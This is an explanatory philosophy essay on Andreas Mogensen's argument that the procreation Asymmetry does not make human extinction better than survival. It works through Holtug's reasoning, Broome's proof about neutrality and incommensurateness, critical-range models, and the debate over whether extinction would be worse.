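# Andreas Mogensen's "Do not go gentle": why the procreation Asymmetry does not make human extinction better

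## The argument that the Asymmetry favours extinction, and Mogensen's reply in outline

Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy that deals with choices affecting how many people will ever live and who they will be. These choices include whether to have a child and almost any large public policy, since policies shift the timing of conceptions and so change which people come to exist. Many people accept the procreation Asymmetry, one of the best-known ideas in the field. They think it would be bad to create a child whose life would be miserable from beginning to end, but see nothing good, in itself, in creating one more happy child.

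Several philosophers have argued that anyone who holds both of these opinions must also think that the world would be better if humanity died out. Andreas Mogensen (2021), in *Do not go gentle*, argued that this does not follow. The short paper was published by the Global Priorities Institute at the University of Oxford, and its subtitle refers to anti-natalism, the view that it is wrong, or always worse, to bring new people into existence. Mogensen starts from a question that Derek Parfit took up at the end of the last book he published in his lifetime, which is whether the good in human history, including the future, will outweigh the bad. Parfit leaned towards yes. If the Asymmetry had the consequence that its critics allege, a handful of miserable lives would be enough to make the answer no, and a philosopher could settle what seems to be an empirical question without studying the facts.

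### Better outcomes and what we ought to do

The discussion uses a measure of how well a life goes from birth to death, here called lifetime welfare. John Broome (2005) calls it lifetime wellbeing in *Should We Value Population?*, and leaves open whether a life goes well because of pleasure, accomplishment or something else. A life with lifetime welfare above zero is worth living, and a life below zero is not. The population of an outcome is everyone who ever lives in it, including past and future people.

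The notation (5, Ω) describes an outcome in which one person has lifetime welfare 5 and a second person never exists (Ω). In (5, 3), the second person exists and has a modestly good life, and in (5, −2), that person has a life not worth living.

An axiology is a theory of which outcomes are better than others. Hilary Greaves, in *Population axiology*, treats it as only one part of any plausible moral theory. If adding a happy person would make the world better, it would follow at most that people have some moral reason to have children, which other reasons could easily override. Broome similarly argues that a couple who could improve the world by having a child may do nothing wrong if they decide against it. If extinction were the better outcome, that would only rank two possible histories, and it would not follow that people must stop having children, still less that anyone may kill.

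A change makes an outcome *pro tanto* worse if it makes the outcome worse in one respect, whether or not the outcome is worse overall. For example, a new job with a longer commute is pro tanto worse than the old one, but may still be better overall.

### Three versions of the Asymmetry

The name comes from Jeff McMahan (1981), in *Problems of Population Theory*, a review of a collection of essays on future generations. In McMahan's version, the fact that a person's life would be worse than no life at all gives us a strong moral reason not to create that person, but the fact that a life would be worth living gives us no moral reason to create the person, or only a relatively weak one. Other philosophers state the Asymmetry as a claim about obligations. In *The Parent Trap*, Tim Campbell and Patrick Kaczmarek (2025) describe it as the view that creating a miserable person is impermissible while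 failing to create a happy one is permissible.

Mogensen discusses only the third version, which is a claim about value: adding a life not worth living makes an outcome worse in that respect, while adding a life worth living makes it neither better nor worse in that respect. How the three versions relate depends on how reasons and obligations relate to goodness, and he takes no position on that. Someone who thinks only that couples have no duty to procreate has not accepted the claim about value, so the argument for extinction does not apply to their view. Broome, who rejects the claim about value, allows that something like the claim about responsibility may still hold.

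The part of the value version that concerns good lives is called Neutrality. It is the view that adding lives worth living to a population, while leaving it otherwise the same, makes it neither better nor worse. So (5, 3) and (5, 80) are each neither better nor worse than (5, Ω). Jan Narveson, an early defender of this way of thinking, wrote that we are "in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". Broome finds the same intuition outside philosophy. When economists value safer roads, they count the benefit to the people whose lives the roads save. They almost never count the lives of the children and grandchildren those people later have, although these descendants are predictable and will usually outnumber the people saved.

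Mogensen's wording is slightly loose. The 2021 paper states the Asymmetry for lives "well worth living", but then derives from it a Neutrality that covers every life worth living, including those barely worth living, which is strictly a broader claim. Mogensen's later restatement drops the "well", and the argument relies on this broader reading.

McMahan's phrase "or only a relatively weak" matters more. Suppose a happy life had a thousandth of the weight of an equally miserable one, and these weights could simply be added together. In a population with 99,999 happy people for every miserable one, the happy lives would then outweigh the miserable ones by a factor of about a hundred. The argument for extinction therefore applies only to the strict Asymmetry, on which a good life has no positive weight.

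### Holtug's last generation

Mogensen answers the version of the argument that Nils Holtug gives in *Person-affecting moralities* (2004). Holtug imagines a future in which only a few people remain on Earth. They can have children and repopulate the world, or have none and let the human race end with them. They will be equally happy either way, so their own welfare doesn't affect the comparison.

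If they have children, billions of people will follow, and some of them will be miserable. Holtug supposes one in every 100,000, which would be 100,000 people in a population of ten billion. Their misery counts against creating them, whereas, in Holtug's words, "the happiness of the rest would count for nothing". Extinction then seems to be the better outcome. It would still seem better if only one person in ten billion were miserable, however happy everyone else was.

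Holtug offered the result as a difficulty for the Asymmetry and was not recommending extinction. He called it the Problem of Extinction and found it "pretty counterintuitive, to say the least".

R. I. Sikora had argued in much the same way in 1978, in one of the essays that McMahan reviewed. Any large group of new people will almost certainly include some with wretched lives, and this counts against creating the group. Unless happy lives have positive value, it would always be wrong, other things being equal, to create a large group. Sikora thought that absurd, and concluded that happy lives do have positive value. McMahan replied that in practice other things are not equal because, for example, people want children, and that may be enough to offset the wretched lives. But he too found it implausible that creating a large and mainly happy group would be wrong if the effects on existing people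 cancelled out.

McMahan also suggested two variants that might be even stronger. The first is that any child will suffer at some point, and if the child's own happiness cannot outweigh that suffering, it would be wrong, other things being equal, to conceive any child. (David Benatar later argued in a similar way that coming into existence is always a harm.) The second is that every child has a small chance of a life not worth living, and if the much larger chance of a good life counts for nothing, the small chance is enough to make conceiving the child wrong, other things being equal.

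Another forerunner, Stuart Rachels (1998), argued in *Is it Good to Make Happy People?* that the existence of additional happy people is good. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, lists Rachels with Sikora and Holtug among those who have claimed that the Asymmetry favours extinction.

One way to resist Holtug is to question the reaction that his story provokes. Simon Knutsson (2015) develops a complaint by the philosopher Christopher Meacham that a story about the end of humanity brings in feelings about the survival of the species, traditions, accumulated knowledge and a right to procreate, when Holtug meant to compare outcomes by welfare alone. A reader who recoils from extinction may be reacting to those other losses. Meacham proposed a test meant to avoid this, in which a deity can create either of two worlds, both full of well-off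 people whose descendants will go on indefinitely. One of the worlds also contains two extra people, one extremely well off and one whose life falls just short of being worth living. Meacham's own theory implies that the deity should leave the pair out, and Meacham no longer finds that verdict wrong.

This is a fair criticism of extinction as a test case, but it doesn't block the inference, because the theory still counts against adding a very good life together with a slightly bad one. Readers who find that hard to accept, even for two lives, have the same difficulty as before. Mogensen objects to the inference itself, so if his objection succeeds, it applies to two lives as well as to billions.

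### The unstated premise

Written out in full, Holtug's reasoning looks like this:

1. If humanity continues, some future people will have lives not worth living.
2. Adding those lives makes the outcome worse in that respect (the Asymmetry, on bad lives).
3. All the other future people will have lives worth living, and adding those lives makes the outcome neither better nor worse in that respect (the Asymmetry, on good lives).
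4. The two outcomes do not differ in any other way that matters.
5. A bad change plus a neutral change is a bad change overall.
6. Therefore the outcome in which humanity continues is worse than the one in which it ends.

Holtug states or stipulates something close to each of the first four premises. The fifth is missing from the text, and the conclusion does not follow without it. It is needed to connect premises 2 and 3, which are each judgements in one respect, to the conclusion, which is an overall judgement. Mogensen calls this missing premise the Decomposition Principle, a name he takes from Johann Frick's *On the survival of humanity* (2017).

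The assumption that combining something bad with something neutral makes things worse overall went unstated because it seems obvious. If a landlord raises a tenant's rent and repaints the front door in a colour the tenant likes neither more nor less than the old one, the tenant is worse off overall. Holtug's phrase "count for nothing" encourages the same thought, since it suggests adding up a zero for each happy life and a negative number for each miserable one, which always gives a negative total. But "neither better nor worse" need not mean "exactly as good", and if it doesn't, happy lives shouldn't be entered in the sum as zeros.

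Premise 4 is also questionable, at least outside Holtug's story. Mogensen (2023) points out that the argument leaves out animals, whose welfare would also depend on whether humans survive. Holtug may have meant to exclude them, since his story concerns "the last few inhabitants of earth". But Mogensen thinks the argument fails even if premise 4 is true.

Mogensen's reply concerns premise 5. Defenders of the Asymmetry have a reason, apart from extinction, to reject the Decomposition Principle. Neutrality and a modest judgement about equality together imply that adding a good life can cancel a loss elsewhere, a result Broome calls greedy neutrality. So we cannot use the principle to work out what the Asymmetry implies about the future.

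Broome himself responded to the same conflict by giving up Neutrality and keeping the thought that bad plus neutral must be bad. Mogensen does not have to show that this was a mistake, because the dispute is about whether someone who accepts the Asymmetry must rank extinction above survival. Anyone who follows Broome has already abandoned the Asymmetry, so Holtug's argument does not apply to them.

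### Where the argument has appeared

The institute issued the paper in May 2021 as its working paper 3-2021. Rhys Southan's plain-language *Summary* followed on 6 December 2022. Mogensen then reused the material in sections 3.2 and 3.3 of the September 2023 report, a much longer survey of whether continued human survival is desirable. The report names the people in the examples and adds the complication that the same reasoning also makes it hard to say that extinction would be worse.

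An abridged version of the report's third section appeared as "Would a World Without Us Be Worse? Clues from Population Axiology", chapter 5 of *Essays on Longtermism* (Oxford University Press, 2025), edited by Greaves, Jacob Barrett and David Thorstad. The 2021 paper seems never to have appeared in a journal.

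## How adding good lives can offset adding bad ones

Mogensen argues against the Decomposition Principle with three numerical examples, each involving at most three people. All three arguments rely on Neutrality and on the transitivity of "better than" (if X is better than Y, and Y is better than Z, then X is better than Z). A few philosophers, such as Larry Temkin, deny that this always holds, but Mogensen and Broome both assume it. Each argument also needs one further premise, which a critic who wants to keep Holtug's conclusion is most likely to dispute.

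### Why "neutral" cannot mean "equally good"

According to Neutrality, neither (5, 5) nor (5, 6) is better or worse than (5, Ω).

Suppose "neither better nor worse" meant "exactly as good". Then (5, 6) and (5, 5) would each be exactly as good as (5, Ω), and therefore as good as each other. But (5, 6) is plainly better than (5, 5), because one person is just as well off and the other is better off. This follows from the Principle of Personal Good, which says that if one outcome is at least as good as another for everyone, and better for someone, then it is better. Broome concludes that if neutral meant equally good, there could be at most one neutral level of welfare. Adding anyone above that level would make the world better, and adding anyone below it would make the world worse. Neutrality, however, is meant to cover every life worth living.

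Defenders of Neutrality therefore need to say that the outcomes are incommensurate. Broome explains the idea with Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who must either stay in France with a mother who desperately needs him or escape to Britain and join the Free French. Plausibly, neither option is better, but they are not equally good either. If they were, any small improvement to one, such as a safer crossing to Britain, would make it the better choice, which is hard to believe. Similarly, the small improvement from (5, 5) to (5, 6) makes the outcome better than it was, but not better than (5, Ω). The contradiction disappears because two outcomes can both be incommensurate with a third even when one of them is better than the other.

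### Broome's proof

Broome discovered that this reading of Neutrality has a surprising consequence, which Mogensen illustrates with the outcomes (5, Ω), (5, 1) and (4, 4).

The further premise, Non-Antiegalitarianism, is that if two outcomes contain the same people, and one is perfectly equal and has higher total welfare, then that one is better, other things being equal. For example, (4, 4) is better than (5, 1), because it is perfectly equal and its total is 8 rather than 6. The premise is weak, since utilitarians will accept it because of the higher total, and egalitarians have the equality as a second reason. Broome uses an even weaker premise, that a gain to a worse-off person can sometimes be large enough to make up for another person's loss.

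(4, 4) is not worse than (5, Ω). If (5, Ω) were better than (4, 4), then by transitivity it would also be better than (5, 1), since (4, 4) is better than (5, 1). But (5, 1) differs from (5, Ω) only in containing an extra person with a life worth living, so Neutrality implies that (5, Ω) is not better than (5, 1).

Moving from (5, Ω) to (4, 4) makes the first person worse off, which is bad, and adds a second person, which is neutral. The Decomposition Principle implies that (4, 4) must be worse than (5, Ω), but it isn't. The principle seems obvious partly because of the order in which we picture the changes. If we picture the loss first, we go from (5, Ω) to (4, Ω), which is clearly worse, and a neutral addition then seems to leave things as bad as they were. But (4, 4) is incommensurate with (4, Ω), and this alone doesn't determine how (4, 4) compares with (5, Ω). Going through (5, 1) is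 more informative because the last step, from (5, 1) to (4, 4), is an improvement.

It does not follow that (4, 4) is better than (5, Ω) just because it is better than something that is no worse than (5, Ω). With the earlier numbers, (5, 6) is better than (5, 5), which is no worse than (5, Ω), but (5, 6) is not better than (5, Ω). If A is better than B, it follows that A is better than C when B is better than or exactly as good as C, but not when B and C are incommensurate.

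(4, 4) cannot be better than (5, Ω). If it were, (5, 4) would also be better than (5, Ω), because (5, 4) is better than (4, 4) by the Principle of Personal Good. Neutrality rules this out. Nor can (4, 4) and (5, Ω) be equally good, because (5, Ω) would then be better than (5, 1), just as (4, 4) is, and Neutrality rules that out too. The only remaining possibility is that (4, 4) and (5, Ω) are incommensurate.

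The loss can be much larger than one unit. If we start with one person at 100 and add a thousand people at 0.1, the total is 200. An outcome in which all 1,001 people are at 0.2 is perfectly equal and has a total of 200.2, so it is better. By the same proof, it is not worse than the outcome that contains only the person at 100. In *What Should We Do About Future Generations?* (1989), the economist Yew-Kwang Ng showed that Non-Antiegalitarianism, combined with a principle about adding happy people, leads to the Repugnant Conclusion, which says that for any population with excellent lives, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. Neutrality leads only to the weaker result that the larger population would not be worse.

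Johann Frick, who rejected the Decomposition Principle in 2017, has since proposed a way to block Broome's proof. On Frick's 2022 view, how two outcomes compare can depend on which other outcomes are available. If (5, Ω) and (4, 4) are the only options, (5, Ω) is better. If (5, Ω) and (5, 1) are the only options, (5, 1) is not worse. But if all three are available, (5, 1) is worse than (5, Ω), because choosing (5, 1) when (4, 4) is available treats the second person unjustly. The proof combines comparisons from different sets of options, and Frick denies that they can be combined. If he is right, this case is no longer a counterexample to the Decomposition Principle.

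Mogensen replies in the 2023 report that these outcomes might come about naturally, without anyone choosing them. There would then be no set of options for the ranking to depend on, and no injustice. It would be odd if (4, 4) were worse than (5, Ω) when someone chose it but not when it came about naturally. Frick's view is that (4, 4) is worse because everyone in it is worse off than everyone in (5, Ω), and that is true whether or not anyone chooses. This seems a good reply to a view about which outcomes are better, the only kind of view that Holtug's argument concerns.

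### Adding a good life and a bad life together

In Broome's example, the bad change is a loss to someone who exists in both outcomes, whereas Holtug's argument concerns the addition of miserable people. Mogensen therefore adapts a variant from an unpublished 2019 manuscript by Tomi Francis, which uses the outcomes (5, Ω, Ω), (5, 1, 1) and (5, −1, 5). Southan calls the three people Poppy, Diego and Eva. Poppy has welfare 5 in every outcome. Diego and Eva never exist in the first outcome (Ω), and both have lives slightly above zero in the second. In the third, Diego's life is slightly below zero and Eva is as well off as Poppy.

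The argument here needs a further premise, a direct judgement that (5, −1, 5) is better than (5, 1, 1), since Eva gains 4 and Diego loses only 2. Non-Antiegalitarianism can't support this judgement, because (5, −1, 5) is far from equal. As before, if (5, Ω, Ω) were better than (5, −1, 5), it would also be better than (5, 1, 1), which Neutrality rules out. So adding Diego's bad life together with Eva's good one does not make the outcome worse.

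The mixed outcome isn't better than adding nobody either. If it were, (5, 1, 5) would also be better than (5, Ω, Ω), although it only adds two good lives. The mixed outcome is therefore incommensurate with adding nobody, as Southan says.

Mogensen claims that it is plausible, and at least consistent with the Asymmetry, to judge (5, −1, 5) better than (5, 1, 1). The consistency is hard to dispute, because Diego and Eva exist in both outcomes, and the Asymmetry is a view about adding people, so it has no bearing on how to weigh Eva's gain against Diego's loss. Consistency is also all that Mogensen needs against Holtug, who said that the Asymmetry itself makes extinction better.

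Some readers will want to give extra weight to Diego, who ends up worst off. If his loss counts three times as much as Eva's gain, his loss of 2 counts as 6 against her gain of 4, and (5, −1, 5) is no longer better. But the argument doesn't require Diego and Eva to have a welfare level of 1 in the middle outcome. Katie Steele (2022), in *Neutrality about creating good lives*, gives a general method, which is to add people at the very edge of the neutral range and then look for a better outcome with the same number of people. If the middle outcome is (5, 0.1, 0.1), Diego loses 1.1 and Eva gains 4.9. Even if his loss counts three times as much, it comes to only 3.3, so (5, −1, 5) is still better.

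### Which mixed futures are worse

The argument so far concerns only one pair of lives, so it doesn't show that good lives can offset any amount of misery. A simple model shows where the limit on offsetting might lie. It builds on Elliott Thornley's definition of critical-range views in *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology*.

For any number *c*, an outcome's sum is the total we get by subtracting *c* from the welfare of each person who exists in it and adding up the results. One outcome is at least as good as another only if its sum is at least as high for every *c* in a chosen range. If each outcome has the higher sum for some *c* in the range, the two are incommensurate. Thornley compares one person at welfare 5 with three people at welfare 2. When *c* is 0, the sums are 5 and 6, so the outcome with three people has the higher sum. When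 *c* is 4, the sums are 1 and −6, so the outcome with one person does. If the range includes both 0 and 4, neither outcome is at least as good as the other.

To represent the Asymmetry, let *c* take every value from 0 upwards. Steele notes that a neutral range from zero to infinity captures both halves of the view. Adding one person with welfare *w* changes the sum by *w* − *c*. If *w* is positive, the change is positive for small values of *c* and negative for large ones, so the addition is neutral in the required sense. If *w* is negative, the change is negative for every *c*, and the addition makes the outcome worse. (A life at exactly zero also makes the outcome worse, because the change is zero when *c* is 0 and negative otherwise. Thornley remarks on this oddity at the bottom of the range and thinks it of little consequence.)

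The same calculation works for groups:

| Welfare of the people added | Change in the sum | Compared with adding nobody |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 − *c* | incommensurate |
| −1 | −1 − *c* | worse |
| −1 and 5 | 4 − 2*c* | incommensurate |
| −3 and 3 | −2*c* | worse |
| −5 and 1 | −4 − 2*c* | worse |

Adding Diego at −1 and Eva at 5 changes the sum by 4 − 2*c*, which is positive if *c* is below 2 and negative if it is above 2. If their welfare levels are −5 and 1 instead, the change is −4 − 2*c*, which is never positive. In general, adding a group of people makes the outcome worse if their welfare adds up to zero or less, and is incommensurate with adding nobody if it adds up to more than zero. Adding people never makes the outcome better, however happy they are, because the change is negative when *c* is large enough.

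All the premises of Mogensen's three arguments hold in this model. When two outcomes contain the same people, subtracting *c* for each person doesn't affect the comparison, so the outcome with the higher total is better. This implies the Principle of Personal Good, Non-Antiegalitarianism and the judgement about Diego and Eva. "Better than" is also transitive. One can therefore consistently accept the Asymmetry and all of these premises while denying that a future containing some miserable lives must be worse than extinction.

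Suppose 100,000 of ten billion future people are miserable and the others have an average welfare of 5. In this model, that future is worse than extinction only if the miserable lives average −499,995 or lower.

The model also implies that some futures are worse than extinction, and this conclusion doesn't depend only on the model's arithmetic. In (5, −1.9, −1.9), the two new people are equally badly off and the total is slightly higher than in (5, −5, 1). Most people who accept the judgement about Diego and Eva will think (5, −1.9, −1.9) is better. But it adds only lives not worth living, so according to the Asymmetry it is worse than (5, Ω, Ω). By transitivity, (5, −5, 1) is also worse than (5, Ω, Ω). So someone who accepts the Asymmetry can't ignore how much misery the future will contain.

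The exact limit depends on using plain totals because, as Steele points out, how much a neutral addition can offset varies with how one ranks outcomes with the same number of people. If welfare below zero counts double, for example, adding lives at −3 and 5 changes the sum by −1 − 2*c*. This makes the outcome worse, whereas with plain totals it was incommensurate with adding nobody. Giving suffering more weight increases the number of mixed futures that are worse than adding nobody.

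### Suffering that no happiness can outweigh

Some people think some suffering is so bad that no amount of happiness in other people's lives could make up for it. They can reject the kind of trade that Francis's variant relies on. Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, examines a precise version of this view without endorsing it. On this version, some level of lifetime welfare is so negative that adding even one person at that level makes the outcome worse, however many good lives are added too and however good they are.

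This view doesn't affect Diego's case, because his life, at −1, falls just short of being worth living, while the threshold is at the level of a life of torture. Someone who holds the view can agree that (5, −1, 5) is better than (5, 1, 1). The view differs from the critical-range model when the numbers are more extreme. In that model, adding people at −1,000 and 5,000 is incommensurate with adding nobody, because the change is 4,000 − 2*c*. On the threshold view, the same addition makes the outcome worse if −1,000 is below the threshold.

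Mogensen tests the view on Ursula K. Le Guin's story about Omelas, a blissful city whose happiness depends on the misery of one child in a locked room. He suspects that readers who side with the citizens who walk away are reacting to how the city uses the child, rather than judging that no happiness could outweigh her suffering. His own reaction changes when he imagines that the child lives in a distant country and that the city's happiness doesn't depend on her misery, except that rescuing her would destroy it. The Center for Reducing Suffering, in *Comments on Mogensen's "The weight of suffering"*, objects that the child's misery, though horrific, is mild compared with how bad suffering can get, and that a defender of the view could set the threshold much lower. This is a fair defence, but it makes the view less of a threat to Francis's variant, because a lower threshold rules out fewer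 trade-offs.

To reject the trade between Diego and Eva, someone would have to think that no happiness in other people's lives can outweigh a life below zero, even one barely below it. Classical negative utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes only by how much suffering they contain, implies much the same. If the lives at 1 and 5 contain no suffering, (5, −1, 5) is worse than (5, 1, 1) because Diego suffers only in the first. But Mogensen notes that few contemporary philosophers take that theory seriously, and the Asymmetry does not include a refusal to trade. Someone who thinks that happy lives make the world better could also reject the trade on these grounds, and would likewise have to conclude that a future with even one tortured life is worse than extinction.

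One argument nevertheless gives defenders of the Asymmetry reason to accept a threshold. Mogensen derives the threshold view from two main premises. The first is that some number of tortured lives would be worse than any number of lives that are almost worth living. The second is that enough lives not worth living, even if they are only mildly bad, can outweigh any group of good lives. The derivation also assumes that any two outcomes can be ranked, which defenders of the Asymmetry deny. Without this assumption, the weaker conclusion still follows that there is some number of tortured lives that no good lives can offset. Mogensen suggests ten billion as a reasonable figure, which is a small fraction of the 10^28 future people expected on one estimate.

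Someone who accepts the critical-range model can resist by giving up the premise about tortured lives. In that model, 1,001 people at −1 are worse than one person at −1,000, since their sum is lower for every value of *c*. Those who would still let any number of people fall just short of a life worth living rather than let one person be tortured have a reason to abandon the model for severe suffering, though they can still use it for cases like Diego's.

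## Why the same reasoning makes it hard to say that extinction would be worse

The 2021 paper argued only that the Asymmetry does not make extinction better. In the 2023 report, Mogensen asks whether someone who accepts the Asymmetry can say that extinction would be worse. They can't appeal to the happy lives that extinction would prevent, because on their view those lives would not make the world better. But they might think that something else about a human future is valuable enough to make survival better, as long as not too many future lives are miserable. Mogensen argues that this position is harder to defend than it seems, because adding good lives can cancel good changes as well as bad ones.

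### How a new life can cancel a gain

Mogensen's example uses the outcomes (5, Ω), (6, 1) and (5, 5). Moving from (5, Ω) to (6, 1) makes the first person better off, which is good, and adds a second person with a life worth living, which is neutral, so we would expect (6, 1) to be better than (5, Ω).

But (5, 5) is better than (6, 1) by Non-Antiegalitarianism, since it is perfectly equal and has a higher total, 10 rather than 7. If (6, 1) were better than (5, Ω), then (5, 5) would be better than (5, Ω) too. Neutrality rules this out, because (5, 5) differs from (5, Ω) only by adding a good life. So (6, 1) is not better than (5, Ω).

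Mogensen stops there, but the same premises imply that (6, 1) and (5, Ω) are incommensurate. They can't be equally good, because (5, 5) would then be better than (5, Ω). And (6, 1) can't be worse than (5, Ω) either, because it is better than (5, 1), which is no worse than (5, Ω).

The gain can be much larger. In the critical-range model, which compares sums for every value of *c* from 0 upwards, a gain of 1,000 to an existing person plus one new life at welfare 1 changes the sum by 1,001 − *c*. This is positive for small values of *c* and negative for large ones, so the result is incommensurate with no change. Losses are harder to cancel. If the existing person loses *L* and the new person has welfare *w*, the sum changes by *w* − *L* − *c*. This is positive for some *c* only if *w* is greater than *L*, so a new life at welfare 1 cannot cancel a loss of 2, though it can cancel a gain of a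 million.

We get the same result for the gain of 1,000 if, instead of adding up welfare, we make the weaker assumption that it doesn't matter who has which life. Then (1005, 1) is exactly as good as (1, 1005). The outcome (5, 1005) is better than (1, 1005), since the first person is better off and the second is just as well off. So (5, 1005) is also better than (1005, 1). According to Neutrality, (5, 1005) is not better than (5, Ω), so (1005, 1) isn't either, even though one person gains 1,000, another gets a life worth living and nobody loses anything.

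### What follows for extinction

In the model, a change that increases the number of people who ever live cannot make an outcome better, and a change that reduces that number cannot make an outcome worse. This is because, once *c* is large enough, the number of people determines which outcome has the higher sum.

Suppose a catastrophe ends the human race. Eight billion living people lose 30 units of welfare each, and ten billion future lives with an average welfare of 5 are prevented, for a total loss of 290 billion. But the sum rises by *c* for each of the ten billion people who never exist, so if *c* is above 29, the sum is higher with the catastrophe than without it. In that case extinction isn't worse, even though it harms everyone alive and prevents a happy future.

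In this model, extinction is better than survival if the future contains enough misery. Extinction can also be incommensurate with survival, but it can never be worse.

These calculations count only welfare, and Mogensen asked whether some further value could change the result. Frick proposed one in the 2017 paper. He argued that humanity is valuable for its own sake, and that the appropriate response to that value is to try to sustain humanity.

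Mogensen's reasoning applies here too. Suppose two possible futures contain the same number of people. The first has this further value and its people are moderately happy, while the second lacks it but everyone is much happier. If the second future is better than the first, the first can't be better than extinction. Otherwise the second would also be better than extinction, even though it differs from extinction only in containing good lives. To avoid this conclusion, someone would have to hold that no amount of extra happiness could make up for losing the further value. That is a strong claim, and people can believe that survival matters without being committed to it.

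Mogensen says only that the neutrality of additional lives "could conceivably" swallow up the other values, and that defenders of the Asymmetry may have trouble arguing that survival is desirable, even if every future life is well worth living. Frick can also avoid this problem without ranking outcomes, since his paper asks what moral reasons we have to ensure humanity's survival. We might have reason to cherish and protect humanity even if a world where it survives is no better than one where it doesn't.

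### Broome's case for giving up Neutrality

Broome takes results like these as a reason to abandon Neutrality. Neutrality was appealing in practice because it seemed to let us ignore how our actions affect population. But if an added life can cancel other good and bad changes, we can't ignore those effects.

Broome's main example is global warming. He expects it to kill hundreds of thousands of people a year, and tens of millions over time. It will also change how many people ever live, because those who die early will not have the descendants they would have had, and because rising seas will force huge migrations. Broome does not predict whether the population will rise or fall, but the change will probably be large, and the more two populations differ, the more likely they are to be incommensurate. A defender of Neutrality would then have to say that global warming is "probably not bad,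 but neutral".

In the critical-range model, global warming can't make the outcome worse if it reduces the number of people who ever live, however many people it kills. If it increases that number, the new lives cancel the harm only if their total welfare exceeds the harm.

The problem extends to ordinary policy. A tax change affects how many children people have, and a few extra people now mean some extra people in every later generation. On Broome's reading, working out the costs and benefits of the tax change would be pointless, because its effect on population would probably neutralise them. He calls this absurd and concludes that there can be at most one neutral level of welfare.

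Giving up Neutrality doesn't by itself show that extinction would be bad. As Frick notes, Broome does not claim to know where the single neutral level lies. Extinction would prevent something good if most future people would live above that level, and something bad if most would live below it. In *Climate Matters* (2012), Broome finds it more plausible that extinction would be bad but says that philosophers have a lot of work to do before they can be sure.

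### The defence of greedy neutrality

The other response is to keep Neutrality and reject the Decomposition Principle. In *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality*, Rabinowicz (2009) argues that Broome's objection would succeed only if a neutral change left the value of the world unchanged. Neutrality does not imply this, so we have no reason to expect that we can ignore an added life when evaluating other changes made alongside it.

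This explains why greedy neutrality is consistent, but not why we should be comfortable with its verdict on global warming. Rabinowicz replies that Broome's own theory has much the same problem. Broome thinks there is one neutral level but its location is vague. Suppose two people have welfare 30 and 40 in one outcome, while in another outcome they and a hundred new people all have welfare 3. If the neutral level is 1, the first outcome scores 68 and the second 204. If it is 3, they score 64 and 0. When the neutral level could be either, it is indeterminate which outcome is better, and the value of large events like global warming will often be indeterminate in the same way. This is a good reply to Broome, but it does not work against someone who accepts a single precise level, such as a total utilitarian who sets it at zero.

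Broome also complained that the appeal to incommensurateness is ad hoc, because adding a happy person involves no clash between different values like the one Sartre's student faces. Rabinowicz answers by explaining value in terms of preference. One outcome is better than another if we are required to prefer it. If it is permissible to prefer either one, the two are "on a par", which is one way of being incommensurate. Some people favour adding a person only if the life would be very good, while others would accept a less good life, and Rabinowicz thinks it would be dogmatic to insist that only one of these preferences is permissible. If survival and extinction are incommensurate in this way, it is no mistake to prefer either one, which many people who think extinction would be terrible will find hard to accept.

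A more technical objection, from Broome, is that the edges of the neutral range must be vague, and that this vagueness would leave no room for lives that are definitely neutral. His argument assumes that if it is indeterminate whether one thing is better than another, it must also be indeterminate whether the second is better than the first. Rabinowicz replies with a counterexample from the philosopher Erik Carlson. Two philosophers are equally good in every way, except that one is more eloquent, and it is indeterminate whether eloquence makes someone a better philosopher. It is then indeterminate whether the eloquent one is better, but the other is definitely not better. Frick finds this reply convincing.

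Frick's 2017 defence starts from the idea that welfare is valuable only on the condition that someone exists to have it. On this view, we have no reason to create people to increase welfare. But if someone is going to exist, it is better that they are well off, whoever they turn out to be. So (5, Ω, 5) is better than (5, 3, Ω), although the second person exists only in the worse outcome and the third only in the better one. This explains how Neutrality can be true of added lives while still letting us rank outcomes with equally many people.

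Frick also objects to Broome's later formulation of Neutrality in *Climate Matters*, which says that if the added lives are within the neutral range and the existing people are better off, the outcome is better overall. On this version, neutral lives can't cancel anything, by definition. It would imply that (6, 1) is better than (5, Ω), and therefore that (5, 5) is better than (5, Ω), which the original version denies. Frick prefers to leave open whether neutral lives can cancel gains, and to settle that by argument.

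On Frick's 2022 view, the ranking of outcomes depends on which options are available. We could try to protect good changes by saying that (6, 1) is better than (5, Ω) when they are the only two options, but not when (5, 5) is also available, because choosing (6, 1) would then be unjust to the second person. However, Frick ranks (5, Ω) above (4, 4) because everyone in (4, 4) is worse off than the person at 5. We have no parallel reason to rank (6, 1) above (5, Ω), because the new person at 1 is worse off than the person at 5. Mogensen replies that we can also compare outcomes that nobody chooses, which is especially relevant to extinction because it might have natural causes.

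### How greedy the view becomes

Thornley accepts that some philosophers are willing to live with greedy neutrality, even though it lets enough new lives cancel a very large loss. He tries to make the objection harder to dismiss by considering people whose lives contain a little happiness and nothing bad. On any view that treats such lives as neutral, adding enough of them to a wonderful population produces an outcome that is not better than a population of people in agony. For example, ten people at 100 are a better population than ten people at −100. But with a neutral range from 0 to 4, adding 513 people at 0.1 to the happy group is enough to stop it being better. If the range has no upper limit, as the Asymmetry requires, adding a single person is enough, however happy that person is.

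This is a serious drawback, though part of it comes from the model's use of plain totals. The last result assumes that it could be better to leave ten people in misery if an eleventh person were happy enough. Someone who rejects that trade can say that new lives do not cancel the gain from relieving severe suffering. This reply doesn't help with the earlier case of (1005, 1), where the argument used no such trade.

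Another option is to put an upper limit on the neutral range. If the range ends at 10, a gain of 1,000 to an existing person together with one new life at 1 is an improvement, and it takes 112 such lives to cancel the gain. Lives above 10 would then make the world better, so a future with enough excellent lives could be better than extinction. This option means giving up the strict Asymmetry, though Broome allows that some people may already think that extremely good lives make the world better.

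### Choosing under uncertainty

The comparisons so far have been between outcomes, but nobody gets to choose between certain survival and certain extinction. A government can, for instance, slightly reduce the risk of extinction by spending money on preventing pandemics. Mogensen describes the survival of humanity as a kind of gamble, and says that to evaluate it we need a way to value uncertain prospects, which need not be by their expected value.

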